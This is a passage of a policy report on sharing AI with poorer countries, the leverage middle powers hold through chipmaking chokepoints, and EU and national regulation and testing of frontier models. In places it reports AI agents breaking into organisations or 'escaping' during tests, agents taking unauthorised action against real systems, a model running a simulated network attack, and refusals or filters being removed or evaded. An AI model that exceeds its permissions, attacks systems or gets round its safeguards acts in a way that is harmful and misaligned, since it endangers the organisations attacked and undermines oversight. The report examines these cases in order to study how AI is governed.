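India, which now argues for sharing AI, was the country holding back supplies. This is more a warning about every middle power than a case of hypocrisy, because few governments will export something their citizens are dying without. If France promised computing power to Senegal and then suffered a major cyberattack, French hospitals would probably come first. Recipients would be safer with several suppliers and contracts signed before a crisis, though a government can still override a contract.

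AI is easier to share than vaccines because a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. Senegal could keep an open model on its own machines before any emergency, and only the chips and electricity to run it would be scarce. But sharing AI also carries a risk that sharing vaccines does not, because someone could use a model to attack a hospital.

### Whether wider access makes misuse more likely

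*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would buy or develop AI for countries the market serves badly. In a summary of the paper, Google DeepMind (2023) acknowledged that such a body might struggle to share benefits without also spreading dangerous technology.

The risk of misuse depends on what the body shares. Yoruba speech recordings, cheaper translation and training for nurses add very little danger. Most of what poorer countries need soonest is of this kind, so fear of misuse is a weak reason for the lack of funding. The hard cases are models that can find security flaws or help with biological weapons, and large amounts of compute that could be used to train them.

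A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The company banned the accounts and warned victims, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded. Monitoring therefore does more to limit harm than to prevent it. Monitoring also lets a foreign company see what a health ministry asks the model, which is one reason Schneider and others want local control.

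Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Researchers did this in 2023 with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If testers later find that a published model is dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies.

There is some evidence that criminals and spies use such models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Alibaba's open Qwen model to write commands for stealing files. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries that ran open models through Ollama, a popular program. The operators of hundreds of them had removed the safeguards.

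Neither finding shows that open weights enabled an attack that would otherwise have failed. The Ukrainian malware used the model for fairly simple commands, and an exposed computer could be used for crime without being evidence that a crime took place. But the record is also biased in favour of open models. Anthropic can search its logs for abuse, whereas a criminal who runs Qwen at home leaves no log with Alibaba, so nobody really knows how much harm open models did in 2026.

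The added danger of publishing a model also depends on what attackers already have. Suppose 100 groups can carry out a certain attack with existing tools. If a new open model would raise the number to 105, millions of useful applications might justify publishing it. If it would raise the number to 300, the case for publishing it is much weaker. Open models trail the best closed ones by a gap that keeps changing, so testers would have to repeat the estimate for each release. When they are unsure, it makes sense to wait, because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back.

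Poorer countries have their own reason for caution because, as Dennis and colleagues note, they could suffer most from misuse and have fewer resources to respond. But they also have reason to distrust a decision made only in San Francisco or Washington, where a claim that AI is too dangerous to share can also be a way to protect profits. The Call for Control asks for trusted evaluators in every region, who could check such claims.

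Sharing AI could also affect the race between developers. Dennis and colleagues explain that a country may take fewer risks to catch up if it expects a share of the benefits anyway. But sharing the technology itself may bring a trailing country, such as India or the United Arab Emirates, close enough to the leader that it decides to race. There is hardly any risk of this with a country so far behind as Malawi.

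### Giving defenders access first

One compromise is to give a dangerous model to defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The idea is sound, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once the software's maker has fixed it. But Anthropic's programme left out most governments.

Countries outside such a programme may benefit from the fixes, but only if they install them in time. Suppose defenders get a model 60 days before the public does. A Canadian hospital that installs fixes within 30 days has a month to spare, while a Malawian hospital that takes 180 days is exposed for four months. Its position may be even worse, because skilled attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw. A fair programme would therefore include emergency response teams from poorer countries and pay for people to install the updates. Middle powers could supply those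 people, even if they can't decide who gets the model.

Access could also be conditional on safeguards. A country might get data-centre time if it agrees to secure its accounts, report incidents and let the provider check that nobody is training a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues think cloud companies could check this by classifying the work their customers run, without necessarily reading all their data.

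A provider can also use conditions on access to coerce a country. It might require the country to buy only its cloud services, stop building competing models or vote with it at the UN. None of these conditions would make anyone safer. It seems reasonable to allow only conditions that would reduce the danger even if the provider gained nothing from them commercially or diplomatically.

Even good conditions on access to AI can exclude countries that pose no threat. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a system in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Malawi might fail certification simply because it can't afford inspectors, even if no one there is building a weapon. Certification would be fairer if richer members paid for the inspectors, and if a provider had to give notice and show an outside body evidence of misuse before cutting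 off a hospital's access.

Canada or Switzerland could offer this kind of access without waiting for a treaty. Either could host an open model for health and education ministries in poorer countries, monitor it for abuse, and commit in writing to several years of service. The US government could not cut off that access, although it could still restrict new chips. The service would not stop criminals from downloading the same model and running it themselves. But if the weights are already public, hosting them for a clinic in Malawi adds almost no danger.

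## Whether supply-chain positions give usable leverage

Tom Davidson's bargaining plan and the coalition to stop superintelligence both depend on middle powers being able to withhold something the United States or China needs. The best candidates are chokepoints in chipmaking, which are steps with so few suppliers that withholding their product would slow everyone else. But a country with a chokepoint doesn't necessarily have leverage, meaning the ability to change how another state or company acts by offering or withholding something that state or company needs.

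### The five main chokepoints

The Netherlands has the strongest position because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced type. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that chipmakers still need for less precise steps (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the paper that reports this figure, uses ASML's history to estimate that Chinese machines will reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV.

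Beijing wants a Chinese EUV machine to make chips by 2028, though people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The prototype has yet to produce a working chip, and ASML took 13 years to get from its first EUV tools in 2006 to commercial production. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. The Dutch government can stop an ASML shipment by refusing an export licence, and Washington can block many of ASML's sales to China.

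ASML in turn depends on the German company Zeiss, the only maker of the mirrors in its EUV machines. A rival would probably need about as long to copy the mirrors as to copy the whole machine. But the German government would find it hard to stop Zeiss from supplying ASML, because EU law lets most sensitive civilian technology move between member states without a licence, so in practice a German threat to withhold the mirrors would need Dutch support.

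Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its first factory in Arizona took more than four years from announcement to volume production, and a less experienced company would probably take longer. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but moving a chip design to another manufacturer usually takes a year or more. Taiwan's government licenses exports of strategic technology, so it could legally stop a shipment. Taiwan's leverage will weaken as TSMC builds more in Arizona.

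South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply roughly four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron supplies nearly all the rest. A new memory factory takes about three years to build, and Micron has little capacity to spare in the meantime. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* reports that Micron and SK Hynix expect the memory shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030. The South Korean government can refuse export licences, and American rules have also restricted sales of Korean high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

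Japanese companies make around 90% of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all the insulating film inside the packages of high-end processors. Japan's trade ministry can refuse export licences for such materials. A chipmaker may then need a year or two to test and approve a substitute, and the new supplier would still have to produce enough of it.

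### Why control is not the same as leverage

If a supplier refuses to sell new machines, the customer can still use the ones it has. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories own 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as they had in late 2023. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses some of them to make AI processors. Only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. So the controls have made Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive, but there is little sign that they have changed Beijing's policies, other than leading it to spend more on replacements. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers had less than 10% of their home market in 2021 and more than 25% in 2026.

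American law further limits what other governments control. The United States normally requires a licence for a foreign product sent to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 it cut that threshold to zero for certain ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so any controlled American content meant a licence was required. Its foreign direct product rule can also cover goods made abroad with American technology or software, and in December 2024 it used this rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

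These rules let Washington stop ASML from selling to China, but they can't make ASML sell to Intel, so the Netherlands could still legally withhold machines from American customers. The United States could respond by stopping production altogether, because ASML gets its EUV light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego and builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* provides the best evidence on whether ASML gives the Dutch leverage. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their governments' talks on DUV exports between 2022 and 2024. None of the Americans cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule. The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances, and several officials later thought they should have pushed harder.

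Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace what it supplies, a cut-off would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the middle power can survive retaliation long enough. The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) adds that losing one of its few major customers could ruin ASML, and that the Dutch rely on the United States for military protection and access to the global financial system.

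The interviews show that having ASML wasn't enough to make American officials cautious with the Dutch, even in an administration that wanted to please its allies. They don't quite show that a Dutch threat to stop supplying the United States would fail, because the Dutch never made one. The Dutch were only resisting an American request to restrict sales to China.

### A Dutch halt, month by month

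A simple example shows how long a halt might take to work. It uses the following assumptions:

- On 1 January 2027 the Dutch government stops all new EUV machines from leaving the country, but ASML continues to service machines abroad.
- Chipmakers already have 400 EUV machines, roughly ASML's total sales so far.
- Without the halt, ASML would deliver 80 more a year at $220 million each.
- A new machine takes 12 months to reach full production, and its chips take another six months to get through the factory, packaging and installation in a data centre.

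The delivery figure is close to ASML's plan for 2027, as reported in Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments*. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports a similar plan, with about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more capacity in 2027. The price is the starting price that Sim and colleagues give, and the other figures are guesses.

| Months after the halt | New chips reaching data centres | ASML's lost sales so far |
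|---|---|---|
| 1 | As planned | $1.5 billion |
| 6 | As planned | $8.8 billion |
| 18 | As planned, but about to fall behind | $26 billion |
| 30 | 17% fewer than planned | $44 billion |
| 42 | 29% fewer than planned | $62 billion |

After 30 months, 400 machines would be making chips instead of 480, so there would be 17% fewer new ones. Frontier training would continue as planned for a year and a half. After that, AI companies would still add chips, but fewer, and could keep using the ones they had.

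Chipmakers could also protect AI companies from the shortage by making fewer chips for other products, so phone buyers might suffer before AI developers do. If AI chips normally used a third of all EUV capacity, AI companies would want the output of 160 machines after 30 months. The existing 400 machines could supply all of it if chipmakers made a quarter fewer chips for phones, laptops and everything else.

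A halt in deliveries of EUV machines would hurt the Dutch much sooner than American AI companies. ASML would lose $17.6 billion of sales a year, more than 1% of Dutch GDP, though some of that money would have gone to foreign suppliers. In 2024 it spent €16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and elsewhere in the EU. If it stopped ordering EUV parts three months into the halt, those suppliers might start to lay off workers 15 months before American AI companies ran short. A brief halt would cost less because ASML could deliver the delayed machines afterwards, but it would also exert less pressure.

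Two things could make the halt work faster. Investors would react before the 18 months were up, so American AI companies' share prices could fall on the day of the announcement, making it harder for them to pay for data centres. ASML could also withdraw its engineers and spare parts. If that halved the output of existing machines after six months, far fewer new chips would reach data centres from the twelfth month.

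Either kind of halt would hit other middle powers first. In the first quarter of 2026, 45% of ASML's machines went to South Korea, according to Overclock3D, and TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The Dutch couldn't spare these two countries by refusing only American customers, because American AI companies get their chips and memory from Taiwan and South Korea.

Korean memory would run out sooner. If the factories that package AI chips held two months of memory, and finished chips took another two months to reach data centres, American AI companies would start to run short of new chips after four months. But South Korea would immediately lose some of its most valuable exports, and it relies on American troops for protection against North Korea.

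### Four precedents

The Dutch controls on lithography began in 2019, when the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. In January 2023 the two governments made an unpublished deal to limit DUV sales as well. The Dutch began requiring licences for the best DUV machines that June and extended the requirement to older models in September 2024, almost a year after the United States had restricted those models.

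China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023, as customers used the slow timetable to buy machines while they could. This is weak evidence of Dutch leverage, because Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some licences in January 2024 after Americans objected to the surge in sales.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop toolmakers from selling or servicing most DUV machines in China and give allies eight months to adopt similar rules. The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government has formally rejected it, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported, and the European Commission also wants Congress to drop it. In December Congress was deciding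 whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

Japan tried to use its chipmaking materials as leverage in July 2019. During a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work before 1945, it tightened export licensing for three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which is used to etch and clean chips. Japan denied that this was retaliation. Samsung and SK Hynix kept production running by using up stocks, buying some photoresist from Belgium and helping local companies make more hydrogen fluoride. By 2020 South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen by more than 80% from 2018.

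Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023, the same month that a new South Korean government said a Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, would compensate the victims. Japan got much of what it wanted, but the change of president in Seoul probably mattered more than the curbs. Japanese suppliers had also lost business to Korean competitors.

In the Nexperia dispute, a middle power lost to a country that controlled a later step in production. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production abroad. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that go into most cars. It finished about 70% of them in China, and Beijing blocked their export on 4 October. Honda soon had to cut production in North America. China began allowing exemptions after Trump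 and Xi met on 30 October, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November.

China's rare-earth controls are the clearest success. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. In October China announced much broader controls, including rules on foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. On 30 October it suspended the October controls for a year, after the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend an extension of its export blacklist.

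China could use its supply of rare earths and magnets as leverage because it earns only a few billion dollars a year from them, while a shortage can stop foreign factories worth far more. It also has a huge economy and its own nuclear weapons, so it could withstand American retaliation. ASML is in nearly the opposite position, because each machine it withholds costs it $220 million and its customers can manage without new machines for a while.

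Japanese materials are more like rare earths. Photoresist is cheap compared with the chips that depend on it, factories use it continuously, and it spoils too quickly for them to store several years' supply. If only the cost to the supplier mattered, Japan would have better leverage than the Netherlands. But Japan also relies on American military protection, and the 2019 curbs show that customers look for other suppliers as soon as they feel threatened.

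### Whether to use a chokepoint or only hold it

Winter-Levy and his Carnegie co-authors say that finding leverage at chokepoints is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable when AI poses the largest risks to middle powers' economic and political standing.

Brookings agrees that the United States depends on European, Japanese and Korean suppliers, but says these countries should not use their positions to pressure it. Brookings fears that even describing those positions as leverage would provoke a confrontation. Washington could limit what customers do with American cloud services, use military ties to discourage cooperation between middle powers, or invoke Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. Brookings hopes that mutual dependence will give every side a reason for restraint.

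A country can invest in a chokepoint without threatening anyone, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Sim and colleagues recommend that middle powers do this, keeping their leverage within alliances and using it as a deterrent rather than a routine weapon. South Korea is trying something similar. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes the country's alignment with the United States as a way to build industrial and geopolitical leverage.

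But a deterrent works only if the other side thinks its owner might use it. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already had their chokepoints in June 2026, and Washington still cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best model. This is evidence against relying on quiet mutual dependence, but it doesn't show that an open threat would have worked better, since the United States could have retaliated and eventually lifted the order anyway.

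Carnegie's advice to invest in chokepoints therefore seems right, partly because companies like ASML are worth having even if they never give their governments leverage. Brookings is probably right about open threats in ordinary disputes. But if Washington cut off its allies for years, they would have less to lose, and a threat to withhold chipmaking machines or memory chips would become more believable.

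### Bargaining for access and bargaining for safety

A government could demand either access or safety in return for supplies. In a deal for access, the Netherlands might promise to keep shipping EUV machines as long as Dutch customers can buy the same AI models as Americans. Both sides could easily see whether the other was keeping the deal. American AI companies would support it because it would give them customers as well as chips. The benefits would go mostly to the Netherlands.

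In a safety deal, the Netherlands might ask for independent testing of frontier models or prompt reporting of incidents. People everywhere would benefit, but Dutch companies and workers would bear most of the losses if the talks failed. The Dutch would also find it harder to check whether developers complied. A demand to stop building superintelligence would be even harder to win, because the United States might accept a long chip shortage rather than give up its lead. MIRI's proposed agreement avoids this problem by having the United States and China help control the chip supply from the start.

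Using leverage to gain access can conflict with using it to improve safety. A government that guarantees supplies in return for access can no longer threaten to withhold them, which it might later need to do for safety. It could avoid this conflict by asking for a modest safeguard in the same deal, such as incident reports to all affected countries, or by reserving the right to stop deliveries if a developer ignores a serious danger.

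Withholding machines could help people who want AI development to slow down, even if Washington conceded nothing, since fewer machines eventually mean fewer chips. But chipmakers could give AI companies priority over other customers, as in the Dutch example, so phones and hospital equipment might become scarce first. If the shortage reached AI companies, they would probably cut off their least profitable users before they cut back on training the next model.

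Middle powers could also use chokepoints to help with safety, without threatening to withhold exports. TSMC knows how many AI chips it makes and for whom, and SK Hynix and Samsung know who buys their memory. With confidential access to the companies' records, inspectors could estimate how many chips exist and notice if a large number had gone missing. The companies would worry about revealing their customers' plans, and Washington might object, but sharing records would harm Taiwan and South Korea far less than stopping exports.

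### What would settle the question

The MATCH Act is the nearest test of Dutch leverage. If Congress drops the bill or exempts ASML mainly because of Dutch objections, the Netherlands has more leverage than the interviews suggest. If it passes and the Dutch comply, they probably have very little, at least over American policy towards China. Congress could also weaken the bill to protect American toolmakers, which sell a lot to China too, so researchers would need to ask the people who negotiated it why it was weakened.

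If Washington cut off foreign access to a frontier model again, a second test would be whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea regained access before countries that control no supply-chain chokepoint. The June cut-off didn't allow this comparison because, as Brookings explains, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and suspended the models for everyone.

Chipmakers know how much memory and photoresist they store and how long an EUV machine runs without ASML's engineers. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could collect these figures in confidence and work out who would run short first if shipments stopped. If American AI companies could withstand a cutoff for 18 months and Dutch suppliers for only three, a threat to stop shipments would be a bluff. If chipmakers would run out of photoresist or need ASML's engineers within weeks, Washington would have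 more reason to take a threat seriously, but each government would still have to decide whether it could do without American protection.

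## Whether outside rules and testing change how models are built

A government that has no chokepoint, or doesn't dare to use one, can still set rules for what companies sell to its citizens. It can also become so good at testing models that developers want its help. Both are cheaper than an export ban, and neither threatens anyone's supplies. But people in other countries benefit only if the developer changes the model or its safeguards for everyone.

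### How the Brussels effect works

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread abroad. The EU sets a condition for selling in its large market, and a company then meets that condition everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. People in Kenya or Peru get a European safeguard that their own legislatures never voted for.

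For European rules to change the models sold elsewhere, Europe has to be a large market and it has to be expensive to treat Europeans differently. In an example with invented figures, an AI developer earns $4 billion a year in Europe. A new safeguard would cost it $0.5 billion a year there, and another $1 billion to extend to all its other customers. If a separate European model would cost $2 billion a year to train and support, the developer will sell the safer model everywhere. If it can switch the safeguard on for European accounts alone for $50 million, it will probably do that, and nobody else will benefit. If even the cheapest way of complying costs more than $4 billion, it will leave Europe.

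The kind of rule therefore matters a lot.

| What a rule requires | Cheapest way to comply | Effect outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential risk report | Write an extra document | None, unless writing it reveals a problem |
| A public summary of training data | Publish one document | Anyone can read it |
| A filter that blocks dangerous requests | Switch it on by location, or for everyone | Depends on what the filter costs the developer |
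| Protection of model weights from thieves | Secure every copy | Everyone is safer, since a thief could steal any copy |
| Removal of dangerous material from training data | Train one model | Everyone gets the same model |

In a review of earlier research, Schwab and colleagues cite the researcher Christoph, who argues that AI companies will respond to outside rules mostly by writing extra documents. The GDPR made companies rebuild how they stored data and asked for consent, after which running a weaker system elsewhere made little economic sense. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. This two-tier compliance costs little because the company has already paid to build the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

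Iradukunda, another researcher they cite, argues that signatories will treat the EU's code of practice as a global baseline because its safety measures apply to the model throughout, which would make customising models for each market too expensive. This seems right for measures that affect training, but less convincing for filters and account checks, which a developer can adjust by country.

Companies also sometimes keep a product out of Europe. The licence for the image-reading Llama models that Meta released in 2024, for example, excluded users based in the EU. Europeans then miss out on the model, and the company releases it elsewhere without adapting it to European rules.

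### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

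The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

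The code matters because some of the most useful requirements appear only there. Schwab and colleagues point out that Article 55 of the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. The code sets limits of two to 15 days, which might have sped up OpenAI's warning to Australia. The duty to bring in independent evaluators also comes from the code, which allows exceptions, for instance if a company has searched early and can't find a qualified one.

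A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects companies either to sign the code or to meet its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Schwab and colleagues note that signing doesn't legally prove compliance, and that lawmakers have since removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone.

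It is also hard to say how much the code changed. It calls for signatories to adopt safety frameworks similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023, two years before the code existed. Its main effect on these two companies may be to keep them from quietly dropping what they were already doing. Companies that had no framework would probably have to change more, but they also have the most reason not to sign.

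### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91, test models itself under Article 92 and require corrective measures under Article 93. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that it can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

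So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the first requests went out on 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies had to explain why they had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Other requests covered security, outside testing and how providers monitor models after release. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing.

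In September a European Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure environments to test models, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. These could eventually reduce its reliance on what companies tell it.

The Commission next questioned both companies about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations. On 6 November it asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes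 com IA* (2026). She thought the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules, and there is no public record of a developer changing a model because of its questions.

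Any case will depend partly on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market, and legal experts disagree about whether that includes these tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. But Article 55 mentions risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, the EU will have some influence over models while companies are still building them. If it loses, companies could keep their most dangerous experiments outside the law by not releasing the models involved. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the model that opened the Medicare files.

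Even a strong regulator has to know what to look for. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that companies still decide what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants a public list of such decisions, so that providers have to disclose them but remain free to choose. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, but those teams would still need a standard for judging what they saw.

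### What twenty middle powers have put into law

The EU is the most promising case for the Brussels effect because its market is so large. Schwab and colleagues checked how many other middle powers have tried anything similar. They chose twenty jurisdictions to cover nine regions of the world, looking for countries whose languages the team could mostly read. They then scored each one on economic weight, defence, resources and computing power, diplomacy, democratic institutions and participation in international AI governance. The scores range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France without large gaps, so the sample is varied. But because it wasn't chosen at random, its percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

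Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources for rules on assessing risks to a whole sector or society, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, at what stage, and whether a law backed it. They also recorded 205 cases in which a full search found nothing. AI models helped extract about 80% of the records, which researchers checked against the original texts, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

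Of the 382 provisions identified, only 85, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including Japan, France and Germany, though EU law applies directly in the last two. Binding provisions are even rarer for testing. Sixteen jurisdictions have a combined 136 provisions on testing, but only six are binding, and only two of those six apply to the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 allow or require companies or agencies to test their own systems. Most provisions name a kind of test but don't say what counts as a pass.

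The study counts two binding duties on developers, one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. This is slightly inconsistent with its abstract, which says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Under the Korean article, companies should try to get certain AI systems certified, which may explain the inconsistency.

The EU and South Korea are also the only jurisdictions in the sample that base duties on a property of the model, but their thresholds differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the provider can contest this. South Korea sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and also requires that the model be state-of-the-art and pose severe risks. A model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's.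 If the two used the same threshold and tests, a developer would have a stronger reason to build one model that satisfied both.

The study doesn't show whether two-tier compliance is happening, because it covers legal texts and doesn't compare what companies sell or disclose in different countries. Its results do suggest that companies could easily practice it, since outside the EU a developer can usually meet its legal duties without changing anything. Countries that mostly regulate hospitals, banks and websites that use AI also have less influence over the companies that build it.

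Governments can also put pressure on companies without binding law. Japan has no such law on these models, but an expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance on AI. Japan's government also requires its AI suppliers to pass tests before release and again after a major update. If several governments bought AI only on such terms, a developer might run the tests once and use the results everywhere.

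### Influence through expertise

Some governments hope to influence developers by understanding models better than other outsiders do. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) proposes how this could work. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so people have to rely on audits and certificates. The United States and China can't easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically capable country that both consider credible could gain authority by checking those claims. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. The theory is plausible, but an auditor also needs access to what it audits, and the United States and China haven't offered this to any of the three.

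Britain's AI Security Institute has come closest to this role, though with only one of the two superpowers. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that Mythos could take over a well-protected company's network. But they give other governments a measure of progress that is independent of the company selling the model.

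Tests can also reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute reported in July that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten evaluation runs.

The institute has no statutory powers, so it can test only the models that companies choose to submit, and it can't make a developer fix anything. Schwab and colleagues count 12 binding provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in Britain, more than anywhere except the EU and Brazil, but none places a duty on the company that provides the model. Britain's planned law on incident reporting could create such a duty, though a duty to report incidents wouldn't by itself require companies to admit testers beforehand.

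Developers have repeatedly promised to let outsiders test their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before release, but by the following spring most had not given the British institute pre-release access. The developers that signed the Paris Call made a similar promise in November 2026. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already test some frontier models before release. In research that Schwab and colleagues cite, evaluators say their access is inconsistent and they often get days rather than weeks. If a pledge doesn't specify how long evaluators get, what they may see and whether they may publish, a developer can easily keep it without letting them learn much. A voluntary pledge also doesn't meet the Call for Control's demand for mandatory testing.

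Some evidence suggests that testing changes products. In September 2025 Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests to get past its filters, and that it had restructured its safeguards as a result instead of only blocking that method. OpenAI said the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in looking cooperative. But they describe specific changes, and no one can yet show that the EU's questions have led to any.

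These fixes probably helped customers everywhere, because a developer has little reason to repair a filter in only one country. Expertise can therefore have something like a Brussels effect without the threat of losing a market. But it works best when the developer already wants the safeguard to succeed. Both companies were repairing protections they had chosen to build, not cancelling a release or giving up a profitable capability because a foreign tester objected. Anthropic had decided to restrict access to Mythos before the institute published its results, so those results weren't the reason for the restriction.

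### Joining expertise to authority

Britain works with other testers through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In 2025 several of them jointly tested AI agents in different languages. Joint testing is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language, and no single institute can test every language.

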